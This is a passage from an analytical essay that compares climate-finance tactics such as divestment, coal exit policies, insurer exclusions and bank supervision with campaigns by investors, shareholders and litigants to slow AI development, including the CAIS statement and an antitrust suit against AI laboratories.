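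CAIS still had the listing in mind. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports its three charges:

- Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to stock market investors as a core advantage.
- In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The signatories include leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed AI up. Dellinger (2026) argues in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* that the wording is vague enough for almost anyone to sign. Accelerationists probably would not have signed a call to cut off money for advanced AI, and people who think Anthropic's rivals are just as dangerous might not have signed a call to boycott Anthropic alone.

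Bill McKibben and Phil Aroneanu, co-founders of 350.org, signed too. The fossil fuel campaign that McKibben helped to start told investors which companies' shares to sell, and it used the carbon budget to justify this. AI campaigners have no comparable figure for how much development is too much, so they have no obvious rule for which shares investors should sell.

Share prices typically fell 0.327% over three days after the divestment announcements that Dordi and Weber studied. If the statement had lowered Anthropic's offering price by the same percentage, the company would have raised about $270 million less out of $81.3 billion. The shares sold above the planned price range and rose 17% on their first day. New listings often rise because underwriters set the price low, and nobody knows what would have happened without the statement. Still, there was no sign that stigma affected Anthropic's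 funding.

### Shareholder proposals, exclusions, insurance and bank supervision

Shareholders have mostly asked AI companies for information. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* describes proposals the group has filed at Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle. The group wants each company to report how much revenue its AI products earn and how much they would have to earn to give investors a competitive return. These are financial questions, but the answers could slow AI development if they persuaded shareholders that the companies were overspending.

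Earlier proposals dealt more directly with how companies use AI. At Apple's 2024 annual meeting, 37.5% of votes supported a proposal from the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. That is a high share for a proposal that management opposed. A similar result at Alphabet or Meta would put less pressure on management, because their founders hold most of the votes.

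No large pension or sovereign fund appears to have excluded AI developers because of the risks of advanced AI. Norway's experience suggests why a fund would hesitate. In November 2025 its parliament suspended the ethical exclusion rules of the country's sovereign fund, the largest in the world, pending a review. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the rules could force the fund to sell the biggest technology companies over their business with Israel. A fund that tracks the world's share markets can drop a few coal companies with little effect on its returns, but dropping Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet could make its returns differ a lot from the market's.

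Insurers have been more willing to refuse AI risks, though for commercial reasons. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims arising from AI, such as losses caused by a client's chatbot. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. These exclusions could make businesses more careful about using AI but would do little to stop anyone building it. Lenders to a data centre care mainly about insurance for the building and equipment, which the liability exclusions do not affect.

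Bank supervisors have looked at AI as a possible source of loan losses. In its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England cited estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside funding, mostly debt. It warned that lenders could lose money if AI share prices fell sharply. Supervisors made the same kind of argument about coal. The argument gives them a reason to restrict risky loans to data-centre builders, but not a safe loan to a company whose AI they consider dangerous.

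Even a strict financial rule might have a limited effect. In the earlier example, doubling a bank's capital requirement raised the interest rate on a loan by as much as 70 basis points. For a builder that borrows 80% of its money, that would raise the cost of capital by up to 56 basis points. If the cost of capital started at 7%, the yearly charge on servers with a six-year life would rise by at most about 1.7%.

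The table matches each effort to its closest climate counterpart.

| Effort on AI | Climate counterpart | What the counterpart achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Letters from pension investors about the listing | Share divestment | Almost no increase in the cost of equity |
| Requests to underwriters | Coal exit policies | Less borrowing by coal companies and earlier plant closures |
| The CAIS statement | Public divestment pledges | Small falls in share prices, with thin evidence of influence on law |
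| Shareholder proposals | Engagement with polluters | Better conduct in some studies, little evidence of lower emissions |
| Insurers' AI exclusions | The insurers' net-zero alliance | Closed in 2024 after antitrust warnings |
| The Bank of England's warning | Climate stress tests | Small and conflicting effects on lending |

The match for insurers is the loosest, because the insurers' alliance was trying to reduce emissions and the AI exclusions protect insurers from claims.

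### The antitrust suit over a slowdown

Climate alliances had worked for years before they faced antitrust challenges, but AI companies faced one before they had announced any agreement to slow down. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that laboratories could hold safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

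A simple example shows why an agreement to slow down could harm customers. Suppose two laboratories each have yearly revenue of $20 billion, and each can spend $10 billion on training a better model. If only one of them does, it takes $15 billion of revenue from the other. Their profits, ignoring all other costs, would be (in billions of dollars):

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Both together |
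|---|---|---|---|
| Both train a new model | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Only A trains one | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Neither trains one | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Each of the two laboratories does better by training a new model, whatever the other does. If they agree not to train one, both double their profits and subscribers keep paying for the old model. The same incentives explain why a laboratory that fears the technology may refuse to stop alone, and why its leaders might want permission to talk to rivals. An agreement that makes AI safer could therefore look like one that saves the companies money.

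The coal suit against BlackRock and State Street alleges that shareholders with stakes in several coal companies pressed those companies to produce less. The chatbot suit makes a more direct claim, that the competitors themselves agreed to hold back their products. If they did, it would be a fairly conventional antitrust case. The chatbot subscribers also buy directly from the companies they are suing, whereas the asset managers argue that electricity buyers are too far removed from the coal market.

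The subscribers' evidence of an agreement looks weaker, though. The states in the coal case could point to shared memberships, meetings and votes. AI executives can say that a slowdown would be wise without promising each other anything, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the US Supreme Court held that a complaint must allege more than parallel behaviour to suggest an agreement. Competitors may generally lobby the government together, even for a law that would restrict competition. A joint request for a legal limit on AI is therefore much safer than a private deal to delay the next model.

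The subscribers would also find it hard to show that anyone slowed down. US coal output fell sharply in the decade before the coal suit, although cheap gas and other causes contributed. The big cloud companies, by contrast, have sharply increased their capital spending. The subscribers would have to show that chatbots would have been better or cheaper without the alleged agreement.

If the companies had made such a deal, they could not easily defend it on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price because it feared that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. An agreement to stop racing because racing is unsafe sounds similar. Laboratories would have a better case for sharing safety tests or information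 about attacks, which they could do while still competing to release better models.

In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' answers to a question about AI. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption passed by Congress could protect companies from lawsuits, but guidance would not stop a suit by subscribers or by a state such as Texas, because it only describes how regulators intend to apply the law.

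Guidance also did little to save the climate alliances. Britain's competition authority published guidance in October 2023 on which environmental agreements it would not challenge, but HSBC and Barclays still left the NZBA in 2025. They had other reasons to leave, and the guidance could not protect them in an American court.

These cases would also affect a campaign aimed at investors. The largest asset managers own shares in most of the big listed AI companies. If they jointly pressed those companies to train fewer models, a state could reuse much of the argument from the coal suit. Vanguard has already promised not to try to change companies' behaviour by threatening to sell shares. A bank that decided on its own not to lend to AI laboratories would avoid the antitrust problem but could conflict with the federal "fair access" policy. These legal risks are inferred, since no asset manager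 or large bank has tried either approach.

The political risk may change. 东方财富网 reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms and that many of them oppose speeding up AI, though the party has no full AI programme. The change in control will probably end Republican-led House inquiries into investors, but President Trump's appointees still supervise the banks.

### Two readings of the climate precedent

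Tariq Fancy, BlackRock's former chief investment officer for sustainable investing, argued in a 2021 essay that sustainable finance distracts people from the rules that only governments can make. In his view, asking investors to behave better while polluting stays profitable is like asking players for good sportsmanship without a referee. The NZBA had no measurable effect on lending and collapsed quickly, which supports his argument.

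Some signatories of the CAIS statement also want binding rules on AI. PauseAI calls for an international treaty to halt the most dangerous work, and ControlAI, whose founder Andrea Miotti signed, campaigns for laws against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They base their case on the danger of the technology and the race between companies, so using the record of climate finance to support it is an inference, though a reasonable one. Anthropic broke no law when it dropped its commitments to pause, nor did banks when they dropped their climate targets, and a company that ignores a voluntary limit can take customers from a competitor that observes it.

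Official rules are not permanent either, as the reversals in US bank supervision show. A statute is harder to reverse than a bank's policy or an executive order, but a campaign needs a legislative majority to get one passed.

Green and Vallee's results on coal exit policies support a more favourable view of private finance. An AI version of such a policy might be a bank's rule against lending to a new data centre unless its main tenant had passed an independent safety evaluation. A loan officer could apply the rule, and outsiders could check compliance if the bank published the tenants' names. Green and Vallee did not propose this rule, which extends their evidence on coal. It would work best against builders without a rich tenant who could fund them instead.

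McKibben and other climate campaigners have defended divestment as a way to weaken an industry's reputation until governments act. On that view, Levine's letters could be useful even though Anthropic ignored his request, because they brought the company's own warnings into a discussion of pensions and share prices. But there is little evidence that divestment led to laws, and a finance campaign may add even less in AI's case, because state officials and members of Congress were questioning the industry before any large fund had sold its shares.

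The two readings lead to different choices mainly when time is short. Banks adopted their coal policies over about seven years, and coal power stations last for decades. If a campaign took as long to build support among AI's lenders, AI companies would replace all the servers they use today before it finished.
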